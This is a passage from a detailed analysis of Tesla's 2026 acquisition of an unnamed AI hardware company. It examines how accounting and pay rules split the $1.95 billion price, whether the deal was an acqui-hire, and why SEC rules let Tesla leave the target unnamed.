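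Delaware law limits a company's power to decide whether a condition has been met. LeGrow cites a 1948 case in which a contract let an underwriter cancel a deal in its "absolute judgment", and the court still required the underwriter to act honestly and in good faith. That rule would help an engineer if Tesla declared a plainly successful deployment a failure, but much less if Tesla chose another chip for ordinary business reasons. The rule may not apply at all, because Tesla has not disclosed which state's law governs the awards. Tesla is incorporated in Texas, where courts do not read a general duty of good faith into every contract.

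An engineer who won could expect to recover a smaller fraction of her award than the Auris shareholders recovered of their earnouts. A court using the same method for an award that required both staying and deployment would have to multiply by s as well as m. With the invented values used earlier, a $10 million award would bring $4 million in damages. Tesla could argue for a much lower s if she had already been looking for another job.

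Bringing the claim would also be harder. Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of all the former Auris shareholders, in a case that took 78 days of depositions and a ten-day trial. Tesla's new engineers probably have no such representative, and those who stayed would be suing their employer while waiting for the rest of their shares to vest.

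## How accounting rules divide the $1.95 billion

Tesla owned the hardware company by the end of June 2026 and recorded $222 million as technology on its balance sheet. The other $1.73 billion was still conditional, and Tesla recorded no expense for the performance-based awards within it. This split mostly reflects accounting rules on purchases and share-based pay, rather than Tesla's opinion of what the technology is worth and how likely it is to work.

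### The July disclosure

In its July 10-Q, Tesla reported that it had "acquired an AI hardware company in an asset acquisition", according to the passage Electrek quoted. The price was $1.95 billion in common stock and equity awards, of which $1.73 billion was subject to the same service conditions "and/or" milestones as in April. Tesla allocated $222 million to "a patent and related developed technology intangible asset". Sina Finance's news flash also described the purchase as an asset acquisition.

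| | April agreement | July, after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Headline price | up to $2.00 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Conditional portion | about $1.8 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Unconditional portion | about $200 million | $222 million |
| Conditional share of the headline price | about 90% | 88.7% |

Even allowing for the rounding in April, the conditional portion shrank slightly, while the unconditional portion could have moved either way.

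Tesla also dropped the words "up to" in July. Electrek accordingly called $1.95 billion a "final price", but it is still a ceiling.

An intangible asset is something valuable without physical form, such as a patent, a chip design or a piece of software. Tesla's wording describes one recorded asset, which may include more than a single patent. Accountants often combine a patent with the designs and know-how needed to use it, and the acquired company may own other patents that Tesla considered part of the same technology.

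### Whether Tesla bought a business

In accounting, an "asset acquisition" is any purchase of assets that do not together count as a business, so Tesla could have made one by buying every share in the company. Lawyers use the similar term "asset purchase" for a deal in which the buyer takes assets such as patents and equipment, and the company stays with its old owners.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, covers purchases of companies in a part of its rulebook called ASC 805. The buyer first estimates the fair value (roughly, the market price) of everything it acquired, except cash and a few tax items. If "substantially all" of that value lies in a single asset or a group of similar assets, the purchase is an asset acquisition and the buyer does no further tests. FASB gives no percentage, but accountants generally look for about 90%. FASB added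 this test in 2017 after complaints that its definition of a business was too broad.

If the value is more spread out, the acquired company counts as a business only if it has at least one input, such as a chip design, and a substantive process for turning inputs into products or other returns. A company that has not sold anything yet must come with an organised team whose skills are critical to developing the input.

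A chip startup with a capable team and a promising design would normally meet the team requirement. Tesla therefore probably classified the purchase as an "asset acquisition" because of the concentration check, which comes first. A purchase can pass that check with or without engineers, so the term is no evidence that Tesla acquired technology without them. The other likely explanation is that the company had too few employees to count as an organised team.

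The result of the concentration check depends heavily on how Tesla treated the $1.73 billion. If Tesla treated all of it as pay for future work, the purchase price was about $222 million and the technology made up nearly all of it. If Tesla had instead counted the conditional portion as part of the price, and valued it at $700 million after allowing for the chance of failure, the price would have been $922 million. Technology worth $222 million would have been 24% of that, far too little to pass. An appraiser might have valued the technology more highly in that case, but probably not at the roughly $830 million needed to pass.

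### What the classification changes

Had Tesla classified the same purchase as a business combination, several items in its accounts would look different.

| | Business combination | Asset acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Price above the value of identifiable assets | Goodwill | Extra cost of the assets, with no goodwill |
| Unfinished research | An asset until the project ends | An immediate expense, unless it has another use |
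| The acquired workforce | Part of goodwill | Can be a separate asset |
| Lawyers' and advisers' fees | An expense | Part of the cost of the assets |
| Earnouts to sellers | Recorded at closing at an estimated value | Usually recorded later, once payment is probable or due |

Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays above the value of the separate assets it can identify, often because it expects the staff and technology to be worth more together. If an appraiser valued the target's technology at $150 million and Tesla paid $222 million, Tesla would record $150 million of technology and $72 million of goodwill in a business combination. In an asset acquisition with only one asset, it would record the full $222 million as technology.

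The $222 million, which Electrek described as the "hard value" that Tesla assigned to what it bought, is based on what Tesla paid. The appraisal only determines how to divide that cost among several assets. If Tesla had paid $222 million for the technology, it would record it at that amount whether the technology was worth $150 million or $1 billion to Tesla.

The figure also gives little information about the engineers. A company that records an acquired workforce as a separate asset usually values it at what it would cost to recruit and train similar people. If Tesla took on 80 engineers and would have spent $150,000 to hire and train each one, the workforce would be valued at $12 million, even if those engineers stood to earn more than a billion dollars from their awards. Tesla mentioned only the technology asset in the passage Electrek quoted, so it presumably gave the workforce no separate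 value or one too small to mention.

Tesla put the $222 million on its balance sheet as "developed technology", the usual accounting term for technology that has passed the research stage. If it had bought a half-designed chip with no other use, it would have had to charge that amount to research and development expense in the second quarter. The charge would have cut Tesla's operating income for the quarter from $398 million, as Electrek reported, to $176 million.

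Tesla must therefore have judged that the technology was essentially finished, or that it had another use that did not depend on further development. Another use is plausible, because hardware bought for cars might also suit robots. Tesla's *Form 10-K* for 2025 describes how the company uses its own inference chips for self-driving and applies what it learns there to its Optimus robot.

Calling the technology "developed" is consistent with making most of the payment depend on deployment, because a working chip may never go into a product. Still, the accounting is some evidence that Tesla bought more than a plan.

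### The asset after closing

When Tesla issued the unconditional stock, its assets and shareholders' equity both rose by about $222 million, with no immediate effect on profit or cash. Tesla will record the cost of the technology as an expense spread over the years it expects to use it. That would be about $22 million a year over ten years, or about $44 million a year over five. US patents generally last 20 years from the date of application, but chip technology usually becomes obsolete much sooner. If Tesla abandoned the technology, it would have to write off the remaining cost.

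The match between the price and the recorded asset is also a weak clue about tax. A buyer of a company's shares usually inherits its tax position, and technology the company developed itself may have little cost left to deduct. The buyer must then record a future tax liability and add the same amount to the asset. At the 21% federal rate, a $220 million payment for technology with nothing left to deduct would produce an asset of about $278 million, but Tesla recorded $222 million. Either the deal gave Tesla tax deductions for most of the technology's cost, or the target had past losses or tax credits that offset the liability.

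By the end of September, the asset was too small to identify on Tesla's balance sheet. The balance sheet in the October 10-Q has no separate line for intangible assets or goodwill, so the technology presumably falls under "other non-current assets". That line rose from $7.49 billion on the March balance sheet to $12.60 billion. The hardware company could account for only about 4% of the increase, and it made up about 0.14% of Tesla's $157.5 billion in total assets.

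### When a seller's money counts as pay

For the $1.73 billion, Tesla had to separate payments for the company from payments for future work. Under ASC 805, if a seller would automatically lose a payment by leaving the job, the payment counts as compensation for that work, even if the contract calls it part of the purchase price. FASB wrote the rule for business combinations, but companies generally follow it in asset acquisitions too.

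The rule can require a buyer to account differently for equal payments to two sellers. Suppose a founder and a venture fund each own a tenth of a company. Each receives $22 million in shares at closing and a promise of $60 million more after three years. The founder loses her $60 million if she quits before then, but the fund's payment has no such condition. The buyer must therefore treat her $60 million as pay and the fund's as part of the purchase price.

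If a seller can leave and keep the money, the buyer has to use other signs to judge whether a payment is compensation or part of the purchase price. It looks like compensation if sellers who stay get more per share than those who leave, or if a founder's salary would be unreasonably low without it. A multiple of the company's earnings suggests purchase price because it resembles a method of valuing the company, while a fixed percentage of each year's profit looks more like a bonus plan.

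Startup employees often hold unvested shares or options in their old company, which a buyer may replace with its own awards. The buyer divides the value of each replacement between past and future work. If an engineer had worked one year of a four-year award and Tesla replaced it with an equal one worth $4 million, $1 million would be part of the price and $3 million would be pay. Tesla probably replaced few such awards, because otherwise the recorded price would have been noticeably higher than the unconditional portion.

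Tesla referred to "stock-based compensation expense" for the performance-based awards, so it classed them as pay. These awards may not make up the whole conditional portion. Electrek wrote that the $1.73 billion "is tied to performance milestones", but Tesla's "and/or" wording also allows for awards that require only service, and perhaps for an earnout to outside investors.

Each of these would affect later accounts differently:

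- Awards that require only service produce an expense from the day people start earning them. If they made up a quarter of the conditional portion, or about $430 million, and vested over four years, the expense would be about $27 million a quarter.
- Staff awards with a milestone produce no expense until Tesla considers the milestone probable, and then a large one.
- An earnout to investors who do not work for Tesla would generally increase the recorded cost of the technology and would not count as pay.

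An outsider would struggle to spot the service-only awards in Tesla's total stock-based compensation. That total was $2.18 billion in the first half of 2026, up about 80% on a year earlier, according to Electrek, including $1.03 billion in the first quarter. The second quarter's total was about $1.15 billion, more than 40 times the $27 million in the example. Electrek cited the half-year figure as part of a "stock-fueled buying spree", but the deal's performance-based awards had added nothing to it.

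### How a company records the cost of an award

Under ASC 718, FASB's standard for paying people in shares, a company values an award on the grant date. For restricted stock units, the value is usually the number of units multiplied by the share price, so 10,000 units granted at $400 cost $4 million. If the share price later doubles, the employee receives $8 million of stock, but the recorded cost remains $4 million.

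The company does not reduce this value for the chance that a deployment milestone is missed. Those 10,000 units are valued at $4 million whether the engineers have a 5% or a 95% chance of earning them. The $1.73 billion is probably the value of Tesla's awards at grant, and if so, it also includes no discount for the chance of failure.

The chance of success instead determines whether the company records the cost at all. The company starts recording it when it considers the milestone probable, and must reassess that every quarter. It normally spreads the cost over the period that people must work to earn the award. If the milestone becomes probable partway through that period, the company immediately records the share of the cost for work already done. Accountants call this a cumulative catch-up.

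For example, an award worth $600 million might require four years of work and a successful deployment, at a cost of $150 million for each year of work. For the first two years, the company doubts that the deployment will succeed and records nothing. At the end of the second year, it decides that success is probable, so it records $300 million at once for the work already done, then $150 million in each of the remaining two years. The table compares this case with three others, all assuming that nobody leaves.

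| Expense, $ million | Service only | Probable after two years, then met | Never probable, never met | Probable after two years, then missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 150 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Year 3 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Year 4 | 150 | 150 | 0 | −450 |
| Total | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the project fails and the company reverses all the cost it had recorded, which raises its profit that year. It also reverses the cost for anyone who leaves before earning the award. If holders of a tenth of the awards resigned, the total in the successful case would be $540 million.

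If the award instead depended on the milestone but required no further work, the company would record the full $600 million as soon as success became probable.

If Tesla's whole $1.73 billion required four years of work and a milestone that became probable after two, Tesla would record a catch-up expense of $865 million, more than twice its operating income for the second quarter of 2026. No cash would leave the company. Total shareholders' equity would not change, because the expense lowers retained profits while the award adds the same amount to contributed capital. Investors who saw only the drop in profit could easily take it for bad news, even though Tesla would have recorded the expense because it had come to expect the technology to succeed.

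### What "improbable" means

Tesla recorded no expense for the performance-based awards in the second quarter because, in the words Electrek quoted, "the performance conditions were determined to be improbable". Electrek called this the most striking detail of the disclosure. It concluded that Tesla itself considered the milestones unlikely and was "all but conceding it may not pan out".

In ASC 718, "improbable" covers everything short of probable, a weaker meaning than the everyday one of almost certain not to happen. It is this broad because the rules on changing the terms of an existing award have no category between the two. They classify each change by whether people were likely to earn the award before and after it, with labels such as "improbable-to-probable".

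FASB defines "probable" as likely to occur, again without giving a percentage. Many accountants put the threshold at around 70% or 75%. By that threshold, Tesla could correctly call a milestone improbable whether its chance of success was 6% or 60%, and the accounting treatment would be the same.

With a threshold of 70%, Tesla's finding is consistent with an expected payment anywhere from $0.22 billion to about $1.19 billion. This range assumes that every conditional share requires both service and deployment, and that 80% of the awards would still be in place at a successful deployment. Electrek is right that the bet "may not pan out", but its stronger interpretation, that Tesla expects failure, goes beyond what the finding supports.

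Tesla's finding gives some evidence about the milestones. Companies often divide a large award into blocks with separate milestones, and an early block might require only a working sample. If Tesla had used such a block and considered the sample likely, it would have begun recording an expense for it. Its statement covers the "performance conditions" in the plural, so either the deal had no easy early milestone or Tesla was unsure that milestone would be met.

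Tesla had owned the company for less than three months when it made this assessment for its end-of-June accounts. New hardware often needs a year or more of design changes, manufacturing and testing before it can be used, and a cautious finance department would want to see some of that work succeed before making a finding of "probable". Tesla's managers also had a mild incentive to wait. With the full $1.73 billion spread over four years, that finding would have added up to $108 million in expenses in the second quarter, when operating income had already fallen 57% from a year earlier.

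Tesla's pay awards to Musk show that a finding under these rules can differ widely from a forecast. His 2018 options came in 12 blocks, each of which required Tesla to meet a market-value target and an operating target for revenue or adjusted profit. Tesla started recording the cost of a block only when it considered the operating target probable, and it then added the cost for the time already passed. In the early years it did not consider several of the targets probable, but all 12 blocks vested within about five years of the grant.

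The 2018 award is good evidence that "improbable" milestones can be met, but not of how often they are. It is a single case, and people remember it because it paid out so much. Meeting its operating targets also depended on the size of Tesla's whole business, while the hardware company's milestones depend on one technology.

Musk's 2025 pay award gives Electrek's reading some support. Electrek reported that stock-based compensation for the award contributed to a 47% rise in Tesla's operating expenses in the second quarter. Under ASC 718, Tesla would start recording the cost of each block of the award only when it considered that block's operating target probable. The targets include delivering a total of 20 million vehicles and a million robots. Tesla apparently considered at least one of Musk's targets probable in the same quarter that it considered none of the hardware company's milestones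 probable, so it does not automatically treat every distant goal as improbable. But Musk has ten years to reach his targets, and Tesla has not disclosed how long the hardware team has.

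## Was Tesla buying a team, a product or both?

Electrek wrote that the July figures had "the hallmarks of an acqui-hire, not a conventional acquisition". An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its people. Tesla clearly wants at least some of the staff to stay. But it also made payments depend on the deployment of the target's technology, which a buyer that only wanted engineers would have little reason to do. The terms fit a purchase of both a team and a product better than a purchase of either alone.

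### What counts as an acqui-hire

*Acqui-hiring* (Coyle and Polsky, 2013) is the standard account of buying a company for its engineers. Its authors, two law professors, interviewed people in Silicon Valley and described deals in which Facebook, Google and other large companies bought startups but cared little about their projects or assets. In these deals, the buyer wants the engineers for its own work and often shuts down what they were building. In a product purchase, the buyer wants something the company makes or owns, and would still want it if many of the staff left.

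In a "reverse acqui-hire", the buyer hires the key people and licenses the technology they built, while the company stays with its old owners. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* discusses whether buyers choose this form to escape regulators' scrutiny of mergers. Tesla reported that it acquired the company, so its deal was not a reverse acqui-hire.

Chief Executive, a business magazine, says that hiring is the one objective all acqui-hires share and that a buyer's other objectives largely determine the form of the deal. For example, a buyer that also needs a startup's patents has to get the rights to them as well as hire its people.

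One way to place a deal on this range is to ask what the buyer would have paid for each part alone. Suppose Tesla would have paid $300 million for the engineers without their technology, $100 million for the technology without its engineers, and $1.2 billion for both. The parts are worth $400 million to Tesla separately, so the other $800 million depends on getting both, and it would make no sense to credit it to the people or the technology alone.

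Unfinished chip technology and the team behind it are probably worth more together than apart. The engineers who designed a chip know why they made each compromise and which faults they have already ruled out, and much of that never gets written down. A new team could take many months to learn it. The original team would have to start again if another company owned its design.

### The acqui-hire argument

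Electrek's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the price is conditional.
2. Some of the conditions require people to stay.
3. Tesla assigned little value to the assets.
4. Therefore Tesla mainly bought people.

Conditional payments make up 88.7% of the most Tesla could pay. The less likely the conditions are to be met, the larger the unconditional portion's share of the expected payment.

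Suppose again that every conditional share requires both that its recipient stay at Tesla and that deployment succeed, and that 80% of the awards would still be in place at that point. The unconditional $222 million is then 24% of the expected payment if the chance of success is 50%, and 62% if the chance is 10%.

This is a problem for Electrek, which also took Tesla's word "improbable" to mean that Tesla doubted the technology would ever be deployed. If Electrek is right about that, and if the whole conditional portion requires deployment, most of the money Tesla expected to pay was for the technology. The problem would go away if a large part of the $1.73 billion required only that people stay. Then the awards would probably pay out whatever happened to the technology, and the acqui-hire label would fit much better.

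At least part of the money does depend on the engineers staying, since Tesla classed the performance-based awards as pay. But deploying their old company's technology requires more than staying. Suppose Tesla had wanted 60 chip engineers to help design its planned AI6 chip. If it paid them only when the old technology came into use, every week they spent on AI6 would reduce their chance of being paid. Tesla would have done better to reward them for staying or for finishing AI6.

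The deal could still be an acqui-hire if the contract defines "the company's technology" loosely enough to include whatever the team builds next. The milestone would then be a general test of the team's work. This is possible, but it strains Tesla's wording. A stronger argument for the acqui-hire reading is that only a small block of awards might depend on deployment. If, for example, $100 million depended on deployment and $1.63 billion on employees staying, Tesla would have bought mostly people. Tesla has not published the split, which leaves the biggest gap in any argument about the deal, including the argument that Tesla wanted both.

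The low asset value is weaker evidence of an acqui-hire than it seems. Accounting rules treat money that a seller would lose by leaving as pay, even if the buyer agreed to it because it wanted the seller's technology. Suppose two founders own all of a startup whose only asset is a working chip. A buyer that values the chip at $1 billion gives them $100 million at closing and $900 million more if they stay for three years. The buyer's accounts would show about $100 million of technology and $900 million of pay. This would be an acqui-hire by Electrek's argument, even though the buyer wanted the chip.

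The third premise largely follows from the first two, so someone who cites the conditions and the $222 million as separate signs of an acqui-hire is counting much of the same evidence twice.

The unconditional $222 million is more than a token amount by Tesla's standards. Electrek contrasted the deal with the acquisitions that Tesla confirmed in 2019, which totaled $96 million, less than half of that $222 million. Tesla said in its annual report for that year that it had made those purchases generally for "technology and workforce", so it has bought startups for both before, on a much smaller scale.

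### Why not simply recruit the engineers?

If Tesla mainly wanted people, it could have offered them jobs. California, where many chip startups are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) pointed out that law firms regularly hire whole groups of lawyers from one another without buying the firm.

Coyle and Polsky's main explanation is social. Engineers who quit a startup leave its investors with nothing, and they may need those investors later if they want to found their own company. The buyer also has to keep dealing with venture capitalists. Buying the company gives the investors some of the money and keeps everyone on good terms, though the engineers might have got more by quitting to work for the buyer.

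They add a psychological reason from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and feel losses more strongly. An engineer who has never held the investors' share of the price may see missing out on it as a smaller gain, and mind that less than losing the same amount. Tax can help too, because the US often taxes profit from selling shares at a lower rate than salary.

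Tax probably explains little of the deal's structure. If most of the conditional portion consists of ordinary staff awards, the recipients will generally pay income tax on them, as they would have if Tesla had hired them directly. Any tax advantage for the staff would come mostly from their part of the unconditional portion.

Pride was another motive in the interviews. Fortune reported that the vast majority of the acqui-hired companies had venture capital backing and could not have raised another round. Selling to a famous buyer let founders and investors avoid admitting failure, and one interviewee said that "the talent wants the mystique" of a buyout. Tesla's secrecy removes much of that benefit because a founder can't easily boast about the sale while Tesla refuses to name the company, though investors and engineers may still hear about it privately.

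Patents give a buyer a more practical reason to acquire a startup instead of just hiring its engineers. A startup normally owns the inventions its engineers make at work, so if Tesla hired all of them and they built the same technology, the startup could sue. Buying the patents also helps keep the team together, because engineers who leave can't take the technology with them. This explanation fits the disclosed facts well, since Tesla named a patent first when it described the asset it had acquired. It also supports the view that Tesla wanted both the team and the product, because a buyer doesn't need a patent on work it plans to abandon, except perhaps to use against competitors.

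Coyle and Polsky looked closely at how buyers divide the price between engineers and outside investors. Paying investors does nothing to keep engineers at work, so the buyer would rather spend the money on staff awards. The engineers prefer this too, since they receive the awards. Founders are in an awkward position because they negotiate for the investors while discussing their own future pay with the buyer. In 2013 there was no settled custom for the split. Coyle and Polsky predicted that one would develop in which investors get back the money they put in, and they proposed contract terms that could get investors more.

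Tesla's split looks a little like their prediction, with a small fixed sum and a far larger amount for people who stay and succeed. If the target's investors had put in about $200 million, the unconditional $222 million would roughly have repaid them, as in a typical acqui-hire. If they had put in only $20 million, it would have been a large return, and they would have had less reason to see the sale as a rescue. Once the company's name is known, its funding history will be useful evidence of what kind of deal this was. The comparison will still need care, because investors presumably shared the unconditional portion with founders and staff.

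### Other AI deals of 2025 and 2026

Several large AI deals of the same period also included both staff and technology. Most of the prices come from press reports because the companies published few terms.

| Deal | What the buyer got | Payment | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and io, 2025 | The company, with about 55 staff and an unreleased device | About $6.5 billion in stock, including a stake OpenAI already held | Not published |
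| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | A non-exclusive licence, the chief executive and some of the research staff | About $2.4 billion | Around half reportedly went to pay for the people Google hired |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | A non-exclusive licence, the founder and many of the staff | Reportedly about $20 billion, mainly in cash | Reportedly most of it paid at the start |
| Apple and Q.ai, 2026 | The company, with about 100 staff and its speech and imaging technology | Reportedly close to $2 billion | Not published |
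| Tesla and its target, 2026 | The company, including a patent and related technology | $1.95 billion in stock and equity awards | $1.73 billion depends on service and/or deployment |

Groq is the closest match, since it designs chips that run trained neural networks. It already sold access to working chips through a cloud service, so Nvidia could judge the technology before paying. Tesla's decision to hold back nearly nine-tenths of the price makes sense if its target had much less working technology to evaluate. Groq also remained a separate company and kept its cloud business after the deal, while Tesla's target changed owners.

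The staff's share of the price is weak evidence of what a buyer wanted. In its deal with Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, Google reportedly put about half of its money into pay and also took a non-exclusive licence to the technology. The licence might have been worth a lot to Google, or it might mainly have protected Google from claims that its new staff had brought Windsurf's secrets with them. Outsiders can't tell which from the price of that deal, or of Tesla's.

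OpenAI's purchase of io, a startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, valued a team and an unfinished product at almost $120 million per employee. Tesla's conditional portion would average much less, at $17.3 million each for a team of 100 or $5.8 million each for a team of 300. By the standards of the AI industry in 2025 and 2026, the people alone could explain either figure. They would still be expensive hires for Tesla. Tesla (2026) reported a total research and development expense of $1.95 billion in the first quarter, the same as the headline price. Spread over four years, the conditional portion would add between 5% and 6% to that quarterly expense.

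No other deal in the table has a published deployment milestone. Tesla's terms may be unusual, or they may only seem so because Tesla had to describe them in a public filing. OpenAI was private when it bought io and had no such duty, and Apple is so large that it rarely explains a $2 billion purchase.

### Do acquired staff stay?

An acqui-hire is a poor investment if the people leave soon afterwards. J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has studied how often that happens. In Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*, he says his sample covers 1990 to 2011 and includes 1.6 million regular hires, 3,700 startup acquisitions and 230,000 acquired workers. That averages about 62 acquired workers per deal.

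Kim used employee-level US Census data to compare the acquired workers with people companies had hired in the usual way. New employees of all kinds tend to leave more often than established ones, so if he had compared acquired workers with a buyer's long-serving staff, he would have mistaken some ordinary new-job turnover for an effect of the acquisition.

Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that 33% of acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. At those rates, a team of 60 would lose about 20 people instead of seven.

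Kim's explanation in *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) is that most acquired workers have no say in the sale, so they are more likely than regular hires, who chose their employer, to join a company that doesn't suit them. An engineer who picked a 50-person startup over a large company, for example, may end up at a large company anyway.

There is also a reason to expect acquired workers to stay. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, notes that they may have skills that fit the assets the buyer acquired with them. An engineer who spent four years on a chip design is worth more to the owner of that design than to anyone else, so the owner has a reason to pay her more. This should matter most in deals where the buyer keeps the technology, and least in a pure acqui-hire. If Tesla plans to deploy its target's technology, it has a better chance of keeping the team than if it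 moved everyone to other projects. Across his whole sample, however, Kim found higher turnover among acquired workers.

Based on his numbers, the earlier example may have been too generous in assuming that 80% of the awards would still be in place after two years. If 33% of the award holders left in the first year and 12% of the rest left in each later year, about 59% would remain after two years and 46% after four. With a 50% chance of deployment and both conditions required, Tesla's expected payment for a milestone two years away would be $0.73 billion, compared with $0.91 billion in the earlier example. For a milestone four years away, it would be $0.62 billion.

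There are good reasons to expect Tesla's new staff to stay longer than that. Kim counted ordinary workers at acquired startups, and few of them can have had millions of dollars at stake. Founders and senior engineers, whose large awards count for most in the formula, probably helped negotiate the sale, so Kim's explanation applies least to them. But chip engineers with offers from several AI companies are easier to tempt away than most workers were between 1990 and 2011. The census records also don't show whether someone resigned or lost their job, and buyers often cut duplicate roles after an acquisition. That difference could matter a lot for Tesla's awards, because some contracts let an employee keep part of an award after a dismissal without cause.

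In Kim's data, regular hires were more likely to stay than acquired employees, which weakens the case for treating a company purchase as just a quick way to recruit. A buyer that knows this would either recruit people one by one or attach heavy penalties to leaving, and Tesla's service conditions look like an attempt at the latter.

### Rival readings and what they predict

Electrek's April article suggested that Tesla was buying "promising but unproven technology" and that the payments partly served to retain the engineers. Gizmodo similarly wrote that Tesla might want a team as much as a product. Electrek's July article called the deal an acqui-hire but also described it as a purchase of "talent and IP". The press readings therefore overlap more than their labels suggest, but each implies different later behaviour by Tesla.

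On the shared-risk reading, Tesla mainly wanted the technology but did not trust it enough to pay in full. It paid $222 million for the chance to find out whether the technology works, and the sellers and staff bear most of the remaining risk. If the technology failed, Tesla would let the awards lapse, as a drug company stops paying for a drug that fails its trials.

On the retention reading, Tesla also wanted the technology, but its main worry was that the people needed to finish it would leave. Tesla had reason to worry. *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* (Lambert, 2026) reports that former members of the team behind Dojo, Tesla's in-house AI training computer, founded the chip startup DensityAI, and that Shishuang Sun, a senior AI hardware director, left Tesla to join them in August 2026. Sun left after the deal closed, so that departure can't have influenced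 the terms, but the loss of the Dojo engineers could have. That loss could equally have led Tesla to buy a replacement team, which would favour the acqui-hire reading.

If Tesla was buying both, the deal would combine awards for staying with awards for deployment, perhaps held by the same people. This reading fits the "and/or" wording, the patent and the milestone. It is also the hardest to disprove, because almost any later disclosure would be compatible with some mix of the two.

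| Reading | Expense for the awards | The recorded technology | If deployment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acqui-hire | Mostly steady, from the closing onwards | Tesla abandons it early or gives it a short life | Tesla offers the staff new awards for staying |
| Shared risk | Little until deployment becomes probable, then a large catch-up | Tesla uses it, or writes it off after a serious attempt | The awards lapse |
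| Retention | Mostly steady, from the closing onwards | Tesla keeps developing it | Most awards still pay people who stayed |
| Mix | Some steady expense, with a catch-up later | Tesla keeps developing it | The deployment awards lapse and the service awards continue |

Some of these signs will be hard to see. Tesla may report service awards from this deal only as part of its total stock-based compensation, and it may not list a $222 million write-off separately. Tesla's 2026 annual report, which should come out early in 2027, is a better place to look than the quarterly reports because annual reports normally list how many stock awards a company granted during the year and how much of their cost it has yet to record. Separate figures for service awards and performance awards would do much to show whether Tesla was buying a team, a product or both.

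A catch-up expense would be even more informative. Halfway through four years of work, it could reach $865 million if the whole conditional portion depended on deployment. If it were only $50 million, only about $100 million would have depended on deployment, and Electrek's July reading would look much stronger. Tesla would have to say which awards caused the expense, though, because Musk's pay can also produce catch-ups.

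An earnout paid to outside investors would show that Tesla was still paying for the technology, because a payment to investors who do no work for Tesla can't be a hiring bonus. The earnout would raise the recorded cost of the technology. If Tesla paid it in shares that it had not registered with the SEC, it could also appear under "Unregistered Sales of Equity Securities", an item in each Tesla 10-Q.

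The best evidence of what Tesla was buying may come if the project goes badly. Suppose that in 2028 the technology is still not in use and $500 million of deployment awards are about to lapse. If Tesla wanted only the technology, it could let the awards lapse. If it wanted the engineers, it would have to offer them something else, most simply by dropping the milestone and asking them to stay for another two years. Accountants call this an "improbable-to-probable" change, and Tesla would have to remeasure the cost of the awards at the current share price. If they were still worth $500 million, the expense would be about $62 million a quarter for two years. Tesla might make the same change if the technology were only a few months late, so the state of the project would matter as much as the new terms in judging what Tesla wanted.

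## Why Tesla could leave the company unnamed, and who it might be

If Tesla named the target, anyone could look up its patents, staff and funding, which would help settle much of the argument about what Tesla bought. Tesla could withhold the name because US securities rules require a prompt, detailed report only if a deal is material or passes certain size thresholds. This deal was about a seventh of the size needed to pass the two most relevant thresholds. Outsiders have most often guessed that the target is the chip startup DensityAI, but news from the summer and autumn of 2026 makes that very unlikely.

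### Materiality

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), asking whether the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information that investors have. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned a company that had denied being in merger talks, the court held that whether an event that may never happen is material depends on both its probability and its size.

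The hardware deal is tiny relative to Tesla's market value, which was about $1.4 trillion in April. The full $2.00 billion was 0.14% of that, or 53 cents on a $376 share. The expected payment of $0.91 billion in the earlier example, which used invented chances of success, comes to 0.06%.

The deal is much larger relative to Tesla's profits. The quarterly figures in Tesla's April shareholder update add up to $4.36 billion of operating income for 2025, and the headline price was 46% of that. If the whole conditional portion were expensed over four years, it would cost about $433 million a year, or 10% of 2025 operating income. Accountants often start by treating anything under 5% as immaterial, but SEC staff warned in 1999 that a percentage alone isn't enough to decide. They also consider, for example, whether an item concerns a part of the business that management has described as important.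 Musk told investors in July that Tesla could not scale up production of its Optimus robot without more AI chips, according to the call transcript published by AllMind, a financial data site.

A company can keep even a material fact to itself unless a rule requires disclosure. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can sue over half-truths, but not pure silence, under the SEC's main rule against misleading statements. Leaving out the acquired company's name is closer to silence. Investors could have alleged a half-truth if Tesla had reported a $1.95 billion price without its conditions.

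### The Form 8-K thresholds

A listed company generally must report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days. The table applies the relevant triggers to this deal, using Tesla's reported total assets of $143.7 billion at the end of March and its share count in April.

| Form 8-K item | Trigger | Threshold for Tesla | This deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | A material agreement outside ordinary business | No fixed figure | Tesla's judgement |
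| 2.01, for assets | A completed purchase costing more than 10% of total assets | $14.4 billion | $1.95 billion, or 1.4% |
| 2.01, for a business | More than 20% on any of several size tests, one of which compares the price with the buyer's market value | About $280 billion on that test | 0.14% |
| 3.02 | Unregistered sales of 1% or more of a class of shares | 37.6 million shares | At most about 5.4 million, or 0.14% |

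The SEC has its own definition of a business, so Tesla's "asset acquisition" label under accounting rules doesn't decide which version of Item 2.01's test applies. The deal falls far below the threshold in both versions. It is also far below Item 3.02's threshold of 37.6 million shares, which were worth about $14.1 billion in late April. The number of shares that count toward that threshold is probably lower than 5.4 million, because companies usually register the shares they give to staff.

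That leaves Item 1.01, which sets no numerical threshold. Buying a whole company is hard to describe as ordinary business for a carmaker, so Tesla presumably decided that the agreement was not material. If it had judged the agreement material, it would have had to disclose the date, the parties' names and a brief description of the terms. Signing in the last four business days before the quarterly report would have let Tesla use that report instead of an 8-K, but the report would still have had to include the same details, and Note 14 gave neither the date nor the company's name.

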